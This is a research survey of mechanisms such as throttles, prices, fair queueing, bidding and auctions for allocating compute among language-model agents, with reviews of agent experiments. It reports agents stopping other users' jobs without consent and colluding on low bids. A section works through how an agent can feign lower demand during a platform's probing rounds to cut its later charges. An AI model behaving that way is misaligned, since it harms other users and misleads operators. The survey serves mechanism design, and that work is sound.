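None of these experiments tests the central claim that a rule imposed from outside makes agents hold back. Experiments that charge language-model agents or cap their use seem to be rare. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) covers competition for shares of a network. Huang and colleagues tested a fee, but it was for jumping a queue, not for using a resource.

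In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents A, B and C queue in that order for one processor. Each has a six-hour job and then a four-hour one. The first 20 hours cost $30 each, and the next 24 cost $150 each. An agent starts with $180, enough for six hours at the lower price, and earns $500 when it finishes its first job. After finishing a job, it can move another agent to the front of the queue and go to the back itself.

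When this favour was free, A and C tended to do it for each other. They used all 20 cheap hours between them, and B could not finish its work. In one log, A described its aim as "Creating an ally". When each favour cost $80, A and C stopped cooperating once A had finished both its jobs and C had finished one.

The agents responded to the fee, but it didn't help B. Only four hours were left at the lower price, B's first job needed six, and six hours at the higher price would have cost $900. The paper describes only six trials and doesn't report how often each outcome occurred, so this is a hint that agents respond to fees, but it doesn't show how strongly.

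Quotas have had a slightly better test, although the agents imposed them on themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) extended GovSim so that agents could propose laws as short computer programs, vote on them and be bound by those that passed. The laws could cap catches, impose penalties, redistribute fish or expel members. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Together they need 35 fish a round, 7 each, and the lake can supply 50 a round indefinitely.

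Without laws, the group got through all 12 rounds with nobody starving in 21 of 40 runs across eight models. With laws, it did so in 30. The difference could be due to chance, since it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could barely feed everyone, only 2 of 40 runs succeeded, with or without laws. Limits on catches were the most common proposal, and about a third of them passed. Because the agents had to write and approve the rules themselves, the results don't isolate how they would respond to a quota set by a platform.

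Other experiments let agents punish each other, as people do in laboratory studies of cooperation. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, agents played a game in which they chose how much to contribute to a common fund and could pay to punish others. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

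*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that some agents punished those who contributed more, which is one reason such punishment can fail. A 32-billion-parameter model instead punished those who contributed less. The name given to the penalty also affected contributions. Calling it a "punishment" rather than the neutral "deduction" did not lower them, and for some models "punishment" produced the highest contributions of the four terms tested.

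These results are a reason not to leave enforcement to the agents. They are only weak evidence against a platform's throttle, because it follows a fixed formula and doesn't punish agents that limit their own use.

A direct test would be easy to run. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) describes a suitable game, though it uses sanctions between group members instead of a price. Ten agents each take between 0 and 10 units from a pool of 100. The game then triples what is left and divides it equally.

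Taking one more unit gives an agent 1 and reduces its share of the remainder by 0.3, so it gains 0.7 whatever the others do. Yet each agent ends up with only 10 if everyone takes 10, compared with 30 if nobody takes anything. Because the gain is 0.7 per unit, a price of 0.6 should not change how much selfish agents take, while a price of 0.8 should stop them from taking anything. If agents took about the same amount at both prices, they would not be responding to payoffs as the theory requires.

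### Whose self-interest?

An AI agent's payoff belongs to its owner, while its behaviour comes from the model and the prompt.

Models differ in how they treat other people's interests in the same situation. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work overall, so this apparent selfishness may partly have been an attempt to put the budget to better use.

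Prompts can shift behaviour just as much. In a separate test, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them from the group. The share who voted for it ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on one sentence in the prompt. An agent that floods a service may be following an instruction to finish quickly, even if its owner would be willing to wait an hour to save money.

A price affects an agent directly only if the agent knows about it and has a reason to care. Its owner could tell it what each request costs and give it a budget, or the software that runs it could enforce a spending limit. Otherwise the price works through the owner, who sees the bill later and may then change the prompt, the settings or the model. Owners may come close to a best response over several billing periods, even if their agents never calculate one, but that is too slow to stop a two-minute surge.

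A throttle can limit the load immediately, but it deters heavy use only if the agent or its owner connects that use with worse service. If the agent treats each refusal as random and tries again, and the owner sees only that the job took longer, neither learns to use less.

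## What can the platform do without knowing the agents' payoffs?

A platform can keep its service running without knowing what any job is worth. To cap the number of requests in progress at a gateway, it needs to know only how much the server can handle. Payoffs matter when the platform also wants the capacity to go to the agents that value it most.

### What an equal share requires

On the radio channel, Park and van der Schaar's manager can calculate and enforce the equal target 1/n without knowing any user's value kᵢ, because kᵢ doesn't change which choice is best for the user. Canzian and colleagues' individual throttle needs even less information, since it works on any user who prefers more throughput to less.

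The manager needs to know how many users there are, how often each one sends, and that they all want more throughput. A user who wants only a little does no harm, because it sends less than its target. A user who profits from an outage is more dangerous, because it doesn't mind losing its own throughput and so the throttle gives it no reason to stop.

Canzian and colleagues nevertheless say a designer must know users' payoffs to set either a throttle or a price, because they want to maximise the users' combined payoff. That requires a larger target for users who care more about throughput. A platform without this aim can do without the information.

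A platform that doesn't know the agents' payoffs can set equal targets, but in Park and van der Schaar's example with ten users, these delivered about a quarter less value than targets in proportion to value. The loss is about the same with three users or a hundred. With three users, whose packets are worth 1, 2 and 3, the total per slot is 0.89 with equal targets and 1.17 with proportional ones. The highest possible total is 3, but the manager could reach it only by giving the whole channel to the user with the most valuable packets. Even a manager who knew every value would have to decide how much to favour the users who gain most.

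### The cost of a wrong price

The right fixed price depends on the agents' payoffs, even if the platform only wants to prevent collapse. In Canzian and colleagues' model, a user with weight θ sends with probability θ/c at price c, and the best price is the sum of the weights, which is 4 for four users with θ = 1. The table shows what happens at other prices.

| Price | Each user's sending probability | Share of slots that deliver a packet |
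|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.21 |

A platform that is unsure of the right price should set it too high rather than too low. A price four times too high halves throughput, while one four times too low causes a complete collapse. In larger groups the collapse is partial but still severe. With a hundred users, 7% of slots succeed when the price is four times too low, compared with 37% at the right price.

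A correctly set price can also become wrong when θ changes. If urgent work quadruples every user's θ while the price stays at 4, all four users send in every slot and nothing gets through. The throttle still holds each user's sending probability at 0.25 and keeps throughput at 0.42, whatever θ is.

But the throttle also ignores differences in need. Suppose one user's θ rises to 5 while the others stay at 1. The best price is then 8, at which the urgent user sends with probability 0.625 and each of the others with probability 0.125. The urgent user gets a packet through in 42% of slots and each of the others in 3.6%, while the equal-share throttle would give each of the four 10.5%. The platform needs only the sum of the weights to set the price, and the users reveal which of them needs more by how much they buy.

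### Fair queueing

When a server handles requests in order of arrival, a heavy user delays everyone else about as much as itself. Fair queueing keeps a separate queue for each user and serves the queues in turn. *Making Greed Work in Networks* (Shenker, 1995) examines which ways of ordering a queue work well when every user is selfish and the operator doesn't know what any of them wants.

In the model, users send jobs at random times to one server. Each user chooses its sending rate, and likes a higher rate but dislikes having jobs stuck in the system. How it weighs the two is private. Shenker compares serving jobs in order of arrival with Fair Share, an idealised form of fair queueing.

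Suppose the server can handle one job a second on average, A sends 0.1 jobs a second and B sends 0.6. Fair Share gives top priority to all of A's jobs and to an equal flow of B's, 0.1 a second. B's other jobs wait until there is no top-priority work. The table gives the average number of seconds a job spends in the system.

| | A, order of arrival | A, Fair Share | B, order of arrival | B, Fair Share |
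|---|---|---|---|---|
| B sends 0.6 a second | 3.3 | 1.25 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| B sends 0.85 a second | 20 | 1.25 | 20 | 22.2 |

Under Fair Share, B bears all the extra delay it causes. A's delay stays the same, and would do so even if B sent more than the server could handle.

Shenker proves that Fair Share has the following properties, whatever the users' preferences:

- There is exactly one Nash equilibrium.
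- A user who has chosen its best rate never prefers another user's combination of rate and congestion.
- Users reach the equilibrium by any reasonable kind of trial and error.
- No user gains by acting as a Stackelberg leader towards the others.
- A user's congestion is never worse than it would be if everybody else sent at that user's own rate.

Serving jobs in order of arrival guarantees none of these. In one of Shenker's examples, when more than two identical users all adjust their rates at once, they move further from the equilibrium with every step. Fair Share is the only rule with any of these properties within a broad class of rules under which one user's extra traffic never speeds up another's. The third property is particularly useful for AI agents, which can experiment with their settings more easily than they can calculate an equilibrium.

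Selfish users gain less without Fair Share. Suppose four identical users each gain 1 for every job they send and lose 0.1 a second for every job they have in the system. If the server handles jobs in order of arrival, the users load it to 80% of capacity and together gain 0.40 a second. Under Fair Share, they load it to 68% and gain 0.47, the most they could get. As the number of users grows, their total gain falls towards zero with service in order of arrival but stays at 0.47 under Fair Share.

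This success depends on the users being alike. Shenker proves that no rule in the class guarantees a Pareto efficient equilibrium for every mix of preferences. Fair Share protects light users, but it cannot take into account that a heavy user's work is more urgent.

Fair queueing in practice rests on the same intuition as Fair Share, but Shenker does not claim that the two are mathematically equivalent. An AI platform would have to allocate turns among agents by the amount of computing each request needs, not by the number of requests, and it would have to limit the length of each queue. An agent that retries too often mostly delays itself, but if all the agents' requests time out together, every queue can fill up with work that nobody is waiting for. The platform also has to know which requests come from the same user. Shenker already counts opening several connections at once as cheating.

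Fair queueing adjusts automatically when users come and go, unlike the throttle with a fixed target of 1/n. If only five of a hundred users have work, those five share the whole server.

### Bidding for a share

Users can also tell the platform how much they need by bidding. Under a rule that the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed in 1997, each user pays a bid of its choosing and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids. If A pays 2 and B pays 1, A gets two-thirds. The price of the whole capacity is the sum of the bids, so the platform doesn't have to set one.

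If every user takes the price as given, this rule produces the highest possible total utility, meaning the total value of the service to its users before payments. Large users have a reason to hold back, however, because a higher bid raises the price of everything they buy. A user with share d of the capacity bids up to the point where

(value of a little more capacity) × (1 − d) = price.

A user with a tiny share of the capacity behaves almost as if the price were fixed, while a user with half the capacity acts as if more capacity were worth only half its actual value to them.

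Suppose the whole capacity is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, with smaller shares worth proportionally less. The best division gives everything to A, for a total value of 2. In equilibrium, A bids 4/9 and B bids 2/9, so A gets two-thirds of the capacity and the total value is 5/3, or 83% of the maximum.

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, prove that total utility at equilibrium is always at least 75% of the maximum. They first show that straight-line utilities, like those of A and B, are the worst case. Replacing each user's utility curve with a straight line that has the same slope at the equilibrium leaves the equilibrium unchanged and never reduces the loss. They then show that, among straight-line utilities, the loss is greatest with one large user and very many small ones.

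Let the capacity be worth 1 to the large user and s to each small user. The small users' shares are negligible, so they bid the price up to s. The large user stops when 1 − d = s, which gives it a share of 1 − s. The total value is then

(1 − s) × 1 + s × s = 1 − s + s².

This is lowest at s = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The best total is 1, because the large user could have had everything.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

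- There are at least two users, and each values the service in money.
- More capacity is always worth something, but each extra unit is worth no more than the one before.
- The platform can divide the capacity into shares of any size.
- Users reach the Nash equilibrium.

The second assumption could easily fail for AI agents. If an agent needs 20 answers to finish a job and gets nothing for 19, all the value comes from the twentieth, and the guarantee no longer applies.

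The 75% figure also excludes what users pay. If n identical users each value the whole capacity at 1, their bids add up to (n − 1)/n, so ten such users pay 90% of the value they receive. As with Naor's toll, whether that matters depends on who gets the money.

Agents often need several services at once, such as a model and a search tool. Johari and Tsitsiklis extend the rule to users who bid separately for each resource, and the 75% bound still holds. Separate bids alone may not produce an equilibrium, because when a resource has spare capacity, somebody is always paying for more of it than they can use and will cut their bid. Johari and Tsitsiklis therefore let users request such a resource for free when nobody else is paying for it.

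The bound also assumes that capacity is fixed. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*, by Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, lets capacity grow at a rising cost, as it would for a platform that can rent more processors. Strategic bidding then loses at most about 34% of the best possible surplus, which is utility minus the cost of capacity.

### A price that follows the load

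A platform can also find the right price by trial and error, raising it when use is above a target and lowering it when use is below. The Ethereum blockchain sets its base fee this way. *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* (Kelly, 2003) describes the theory for computer networks. If users respond to the current price at once and ignore their own effect on it, the price settles at the same level from any starting point. That level maximises total utility minus the harm from congestion. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) proves stability with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that shrinks as the system adjusts.

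Without delays, the result holds however strongly the price reacts to the load. But real platforms measure load over an interval, and agents take time to respond. Kelly identifies two causes of instability: strong reactions combined with delay, and random fluctuations in traffic.

Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a minute and agents send 400/c requests a minute at price c, so the right price is 4. Every minute, the platform changes the price by g times the percentage by which use exceeds capacity. If g = 0.5 and use is 20% over capacity, the price rises by 10%. The table starts from a price of 2, at which agents send twice as many requests as the service can handle.

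| Minute | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 1, with load figures one minute late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.88 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 3.97 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With up-to-date figures, the rule reaches the right price in one step when g = 1. When the figures are a minute late, the same rule keeps raising the price after demand has fallen and keeps cutting it after demand has recovered, so use swings between 50 and 200 requests a minute indefinitely. For use to settle in this example, g has to be below 2 with no extra delay, below 1 with a one-minute delay, and below about 0.15 with a ten-minute delay.

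The safe value of g also depends on payoffs. In the example, a 1% rise in price cuts demand by about 1%. If it cut demand by 2%, the highest safe g would be half as large. When many agents have tasks worth about the same, demand is so sensitive to price that almost any g is too high. The platform therefore needs to know an upper limit on how sharply demand responds to price, though it doesn't need to know what the tasks are worth.

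A cautious platform can choose a small g, but the price then takes longer to correct. At g = 0.1, closing half the gap takes about seven minutes, so a two-minute surge ends first. Averaging the load over a longer period filters out random bursts but also adds delay. A load-driven price therefore works better for slow changes in demand, with a cap for sudden surges.

The table compares what a platform has to find out under each rule.

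| Rule | What the platform must measure | What it must know about payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle with equal shares | Each user's use and the number of users | That users want more service |
| Throttle with shares based on need | Each user's use | Each user's relative need |
| Fixed price | Each user's use | Total demand at each price |
| Fair queueing | Who sent each request and how much work it takes | That users want more service and less delay |
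| Proportional-share bidding | Bids and capacity | That each extra unit is worth no more than the one before |
| Load-driven price | Total load, and each user's use for billing | How sharply demand could respond |

### Language-model agents and two charging rules

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, published in April 2026, tested agents under Kelly's bidding rule and in Cournot competition, a standard model in which the price depends on the total quantity all participants choose. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro in separate sessions and could not message each other.

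In the main bidding experiment, two agents each valued the whole resource at 2. In the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the resource and keeps a net payoff of 0.5. Agents instructed to maximise only their current-round payoff settled at the equilibrium. Agents instructed to maximise their total payoff over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on their starting bids. When the prompt did not give the number of rounds, play was unstable.

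From a third prompt, the agents learned that there would be ten rounds and that if they all cut their bids by the same factor, they would get the same shares for less money. The prompt also included advice to bid low, match an opponent who did the same, and punish one who did not. The agents cut their bids towards zero. In one round they bid 0.1 and 0.2, and the lower bidder decided to stay at 0.1, hoping the other would follow. If both bid 0.1, each keeps 0.9. A selfish agent would answer a bid of 0.1 with about 0.35 and keep 1.21, so the agents were passing up a real gain. But since the prompt recommended this strategy, the experiment mostly shows that they can follow it.

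The paper treats low bids as the social optimum because it counts only the agents' payoffs after payment. To the platform, low bids look like collusion, since the agents still split the whole resource equally but the platform collects 0.2 instead of 1. Johari and Tsitsiklis count total utility before payments, and by that measure low bids are no improvement, since both outcomes deliver the full value of 2.

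In the Cournot game, two agents each chose how much to use and paid a simple load-driven price per unit, equal to their combined use. Each unit was worth 15. Selfish agents would each use 5 units and earn a net 25, while cooperating agents would each use 3.75 and earn a net 28.1. Both began at 5. One cut its use to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and both were at 3.75 by the fifth round.

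Cooperation resumed after an interruption but broke down near the final round. When the experimenters made one agent's opponent raise its use to 5.625, the agent raised its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the opponent cut back. In another run, an agent raised its use to 4.5 in the ninth round and played its selfish best response in the tenth and last.

Whether a platform should welcome this restraint depends on what the charge represents. If it is delay, which nobody collects as revenue, cooperation raises the agents' total gain from 50 to 56.25, the highest possible. If it is money, and serving X units costs the platform X²/2, total surplus is highest at 15 units. Selfish agents then use 10 units and achieve 89% of the maximum surplus, while cooperating agents use 7.5 and achieve 75%. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006) prove in *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded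 Efficiency Loss* that selfish users lose at most a third of the maximum surplus under a mechanism based on the Cournot game, if the cost of each extra unit rises linearly. That guarantee does not cover users who jointly hold back to lower the price.

Cooperation also failed under two conditions that are likely on a real platform. When agents saw only the total of everyone's choices, they acted erratically, although the total is all they need to work out a best response. When one agent valued the resource much more than the other, both switched abruptly to roughly selfish play. The evidence is thin because the paper shows three runs of the bidding game and single runs for most other results.

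Erratic agents would do less harm under Kelly's bidding rule than under a price per unit. Their shares add up to the capacity however badly they bid, so the worst result is that the wrong agents get served. With a price per unit and no cap, agents that misjudge the price can still overload the service.

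## Can the platform learn the payoffs by watching agents or asking them?

A platform can try to learn what agents' work is worth by watching how they respond to price changes or by asking them. Either way, an agent may have a reason to mislead the platform, because what the agent reveals affects what it pays later.

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) presents an algorithm for calculating payments to several followers, but the algorithm requires models of the followers' decisions. A platform that serves other people's agents has no such models.

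### Varying the price

An agent that responds to prices uses a service until one more unit is worth no more than it costs. If the agent uses 8 units at a price of 4 and 6 units at a price of 6, the platform can draw a line through the two points. On that line, one more unit is worth 12 − x to an agent already using x units, so a price of 7 should reduce its use to 5. The line is harder to estimate for real agents, because their use also varies for other reasons and depends on how heavily others use the service.

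Vasileiou and colleagues have a method that allows for both. The platform chooses a target level of use for each agent and charges it

p × (use − target), plus a fixed amount.

An agent that meets its target pays only the fixed amount, which can be zero. The right slope p is what one more unit would be worth to the agent at the target. The agent will go over its target if p is too low and stay under it if p is too high.

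To find the right slopes, the platform models each agent's value for one more unit as a polynomial in all agents' use, with unknown coefficients. When every agent settles between its minimum and maximum use, each agent's value for one more unit equals its slope. This gives one equation per agent, and the platform fits the coefficients to all the equations collected so far. It discards any round in which an agent is at its minimum or maximum, because that agent's equation no longer holds. Agents that always use up their rate limit would therefore produce no usable data.

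The platform alternates between probing, when it draws the slopes at random, and exploiting, when it uses its current estimates. It probes whenever its information about the coefficients falls below a threshold that grows as t^(1/2) log t, where t is the number of rounds, so probing becomes rarer but never stops. The squared error of the estimates falls as t^(−1/2), so the error falls as t^(−1/4) and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. Regret, the sum of the squared gaps between the actual and the best possible social cost, grows no faster than t^(1/2) log t, so the average squared gap shrinks towards zero.

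In the simulations with three agents, the polynomial for each agent's payoff required ten coefficients. With a hundred agents, the same kind of polynomial would need 5,151 coefficients per agent. A platform could cut this to six by assuming that each agent's payoff depends only on its own use and the total use.

The guarantees rest on four main assumptions:

- Each agent's preferences stay the same, apart from random noise.
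- The polynomial has the right form. In a test where it did not, the error in the charges levelled off above zero.
- The agents have exactly one equilibrium and reach it in every round.
- Each agent responds only to the current charge and ignores how its response will affect later ones.

Probing could also be risky on a busy service. Vasileiou and colleagues draw the random slopes from a normal distribution centred on zero, so half of them are negative, which means the platform pays the agent to use more. A platform near capacity would have to keep a cap in place while it probed.

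### Finding the point where an agent switches

If an agent can only choose between a few actions, most small price changes have no effect, and the platform has to find the price at which the agent switches. In the flooding game, with the other agent holding back, an ordinary agent stops flooding at a fee of 2 and the agent with urgent work stops at a fee of 20. If the platform knows only that the switching point is between 0 and 32, it can try 16, then 8 if the agent stops flooding or 24 if it doesn't, and so on. Eight trials narrow the range to a width of 0.125, and each further trial halves it.

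Letchford and colleagues (2009) and Peng and colleagues (2019) studied how to learn the best commitment in more general games with a finite number of actions. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) explains that the leader's possible commitments divide into regions with flat sides, and that the follower's best response is the same throughout each region. A leader that finds the boundaries between regions can calculate its best commitment without learning the follower's payoffs.

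An algorithm in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) finds a region's boundary by starting from a point inside the region and testing towards the corners of the area the region might cover. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of terms the leader varies. A box has 4 corners in two dimensions and more than a million in twenty, so a platform that learns this way should vary only a few terms at once.

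A single misleading response can also send a binary search permanently into the wrong half. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* therefore extends the approach to followers whose responses are only approximately best.

### A learned model of an agent's responses

*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) applies the leader-follower idea to language-model agents, but the leader and follower are two parts of one system. The leader, a controller, sets a quality target and a subsidy α between 0 and 1. The follower, which carries out the task, then chooses how much of the conversation to keep, how detailed to make its prompts and how much to use tools. It treats each token as costing (1 − α) times its real cost, so a higher subsidy encourages more thorough work.

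Wang trained a model to predict the response to each target and subsidy, then trained the controller against that model. The response model learned from labels based on rules of thumb, not from choices agents had made in their own interest. The work therefore doesn't show that a platform can discover agents' payoffs by watching them.

The theoretical guarantee depends on how closely the simulation matches reality. If the leader's payoffs in the two differ by at most δ for every policy under consideration, the controller's shortfall from the best policy is at most 2δ larger in reality than in the simulation. Wang did not estimate δ, but it may be large, because the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.36 for token use and only 0.03 for quality.

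Wang therefore restricted the system to a range of actions that had looked safe in tests with real models. In a 300-turn test of five strategies, the restricted controller used 581 tokens per turn, 17.4% fewer than a cautious baseline, with no statistically significant loss of quality. It's not clear how much of the saving came from the learned controller and how much from the restriction.

### Agents that expect to be studied

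An agent that looks ahead can exploit a platform that learns. For example, if the agent that values one more unit at 12 − x has a target of 4 units and the fixed amount is zero, the right slope is 8. An honest agent then uses 4 units, worth 40 to it, and pays nothing.

Now suppose that in every probing round the agent acts as if one more unit were worth only 8 − x. It uses 4 units fewer than it would like, which lowers its payoff by 8 per round. The platform concludes that the right slope is 4. In the exploiting rounds the agent uses 8 units, twice its target. Those units are worth 64 to the agent and it pays 16, so it keeps 48, which is 8 more than if it had been honest. The agent therefore gains overall once exploiting rounds outnumber probing rounds.

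Vasileiou and colleagues' method would not detect this, because it updates its estimates only in probing rounds. The agent can easily tell the rounds apart, since its slope changes at random in probing rounds and stays fixed in exploitation rounds. The method's assumptions rule out such an agent, but a real platform would have to check use in the exploitation rounds too.

The agent would then have to keep up the pretence all the time, which gains it nothing under this charge because it gets 4 units free whether or not it pretends. Under an ordinary price per unit, a consistent pretence cuts its bill from 32 to 16, because it still uses 4 units but is charged 4 for each instead of 8.

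*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) analyses this kind of pretence with an example about poaching. A ranger can patrol one of two areas and commits to a probability of patrolling each. A poacher then picks an area and loses 1 if caught. If the chosen area is unguarded, a type A poacher gains 3 in area 1 but only 1/3 in area 2, while a type B poacher gains 1 in either.

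Against type A, the ranger does best to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an expected payoff of 0. Against type B, the ranger should split its time equally. If a type A poacher behaves like type B, the ranger splits its time equally, and the poacher attacks area 1 and has an expected payoff of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. The ranger's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.

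The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time when the poacher appears to be type B. A real type B then prefers area 2. A type A poacher pretending to be type B would also have to attack area 2, with an expected loss of 1/3, so it has no reason to pretend. The change lowers the ranger's payoff by about 0.005 when the poacher really is type B. If the two types are equally likely, the ranger's average payoff is about 0.25, compared with 0 if it ignores the deception.

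A platform could use the same principle by choosing terms that make it unattractive for an impostor to copy the behaviour it has to imitate. But Gan and colleagues prove that, in general, no efficient algorithm can even come close to the best policy for setting terms unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem becomes tractable if the platform may randomise between strategies and must make honesty each agent's best choice.

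In Gan and colleagues' model, followers can only imitate a limited set of types. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets the follower pretend to have any payoffs, and shows that the follower can calculate the best pretence efficiently. In one example, deception raises the follower's payoff from α to 1 and cuts the leader's from 1 − α to 0, for any α between 0 and 1.

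Their calculation requires the follower to know the leader's payoffs, but a platform can't rely on keeping its payoffs secret. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes how a follower can find its best false report by trying different ones and watching how the leader reacts.

Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower cannot push the leader's payoff below what the leader could guarantee itself against any response. A platform can raise this guaranteed payoff with a rule that works without knowledge of the agents' payoffs, such as a cap on requests in progress.

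### Learning slowly

Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) study leaders who learn from followers that look ahead, and they propose making the leader slow to react. If an agent values each round at 90% of the one before, a benefit 50 rounds from now is worth only about 0.5% of the same benefit today, which is rarely enough to justify a sacrifice now. The defence works less well against patient owners. A round on an AI service might last a minute, and a company that expects to be a customer for years barely discounts the next hour.

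Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, calculate how much damage a patient follower can do. Their leader learns a single hidden number about one follower from noisy observations of its actions. The follower may depart from its immediate best response, but it has a budget C, which limits the expected sum of the squared departures over T rounds. The smallest total loss that the leader can guarantee, compared with knowing the number from the start, grows in proportion to

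max{log T, min{C, T}}.

If C is zero, the loss grows only as log T, as in ordinary learning. If the follower can depart by a fixed amount in every round, C and the loss both grow in proportion to T, so the leader's average loss per round never disappears. The proof again uses imitation, since if the leader could reliably tell two similar followers apart, one of them would gain by acting like the other. A simple averaging rule achieves this rate, and the leader can use it without knowing C.

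The follower's manipulation can help the leader. In one example, the leader's estimate is too low and the manipulation raises it, but this reduces the leader's average loss by at most about 0.3%.

A platform can make manipulation less profitable by using pooled data to set one price for all agents. Suppose each of a hundred agents values one more unit at 12 − x when it is using x units, and the platform wants average use to be 4, so the right price per unit is 8. If one agent uses 4 units too few during probing, the estimated price falls by only 0.04. The agent loses 8 in each probing round and gains about 0.16 in each later round, so the manipulation is profitable only if there are at least 50 exploiting rounds for every probing round. An owner with many accounts would have more influence on the pooled estimate.

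A common price can't hold each agent to its own target, so it suits a platform that cares about total load and is content to let agents divide the capacity according to what they will pay.

### Paying for the harm to others

If the platform asks agents what faster service is worth to them, each will exaggerate unless exaggeration costs something. The platform can prevent this by charging each agent for the harm its place in the queue does to the others.

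Suppose agents A, B and C each have a job that takes one minute. Waiting costs A 5 cents a minute, B 3 cents and C 1 cent. The platform asks for these figures and serves the agent with the highest figure first, which minimises the total cost of waiting. A's job makes both of the others wait a minute longer, so A pays 3 + 1 = 4 cents. B delays only C and pays 1 cent, and C delays nobody and pays nothing.

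The table shows what B would bear in each place if the other two are honest.

| B's bid, in cents per minute | B's place | Cost of B's own wait | B's payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 | First | 0 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 6 |
| Between 1 and 5 | Second | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Less than 1 | Third | 6 | 0 | 6 |

B does best in second place, where its true figure of 3 puts it. The same holds for any number of agents. An agent bears its own waiting cost plus the extra waiting costs it causes the others. Together these equal everyone's total waiting cost, minus what the others would bear if the agent went last. The agent's bid doesn't affect the amount subtracted, so the agent does best when the total is lowest. The platform chooses the order that minimises the total according to the bids, so an agent's best move is to bid its true figure. This is true whatever the others bid, even if they lie.

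If B paid its own bid instead, it could bid just over 1 cent and still keep second place, so the bids would no longer show who needs speed most. Economists call the harm-based rule the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. The mechanism can only be as accurate as the agent's knowledge, so an owner has to tell its agent what a delay costs.

### An auction for places in the queue

*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports that most large model providers sell priority in only two or three tiers at fixed prices. It proposes instead an auction in which every request carries a bid for moving from the back of a batch of waiting requests to the front. The auction assumes that value rises evenly with each place gained, so moving to the middle is worth half as much as moving to the front.

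Sorting requests by bid alone would slow the server down, because requests that begin with the same text run faster one after another, when the server can reuse the KV cache. The auction therefore keeps such requests together and runs the groups in order of average bid, highest first. It applies the same rule to the subgroups within each group. The resulting order achieves at least half the value of the best unrestricted order. Each user pays for the harm its bids do to the others, so honest bidding is the best choice within a batch.

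Harris and colleagues tested the auction with 1,024 waiting requests for a 32-billion-parameter model on one H100 processor. They compared it with an ordering that grouped requests in the same way but ignored bids. The auction raised total value by 12–18.6% when the values were independent of each other, and by up to 100% when the valuable requests shared the same opening text. Average waiting time hardly changed.

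Sorting by bid alone scored higher still, and the auction reached about 80% of that score. But the score counts only a request's place in the queue, not the minutes it waits, and sorting by bid alone made the average wait for the first token up to 12 times as long. The values in these tests were synthetic and the simulated users always bid honestly, so the results show that the scheduling works but not that real agents would bid honestly.

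Budgets are one reason agents might not bid honestly. An agent that bids its true value on every request may run out of money before its most important work arrives. Harris and colleagues designed a bidding program that multiplies all of a user's values by a common factor, which it lowers when the user spends too fast. If users have different factors, less valuable requests can win. For example, a user with a factor of 0.3 bids 3 for a request worth 10, and loses to a user with plenty of money who bids 4 for a request worth 4. In simulations, this kind of bidding lowered total value by about 10% on average.

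The auction does not prevent collapse by itself. It decides the order of requests within a batch but not how many the platform admits, and a request that bids zero pays nothing however many others like it arrive, so the platform would still need a cap. The guarantee of honesty covers only the bids, so an agent might gain by sending extra requests. Harris and colleagues leave collusion between users for future work.

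### Menus of price and delay

A platform can get some of the same information without asking agents for figures. Suppose it offers a fast tier with a one-minute wait and a slow tier with a five-minute wait. Saving four minutes is worth 12 cents to an agent that loses 3 cents per minute of waiting, and 4 cents to an agent that loses 1 cent per minute. If the fast tier costs between 4 and 12 cents more, only the first agent chooses it.

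The platform needs a rough idea of the range of values agents place on speed, but it doesn't need to know each agent's value. If the fast tier costs only 3 cents more than the slow one, every agent chooses it and it stops being fast.

McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, design such a menu for a single seller of language-model services. Buyers differ in how much they value the work, how many tasks they have and how much they care about speed, none of which the seller observes. The tiers run on different hardware. McDougall and Sankaralingam prove that buyers sort themselves by impatience if faster hardware improves the service more for impatient buyers than for patient ones.

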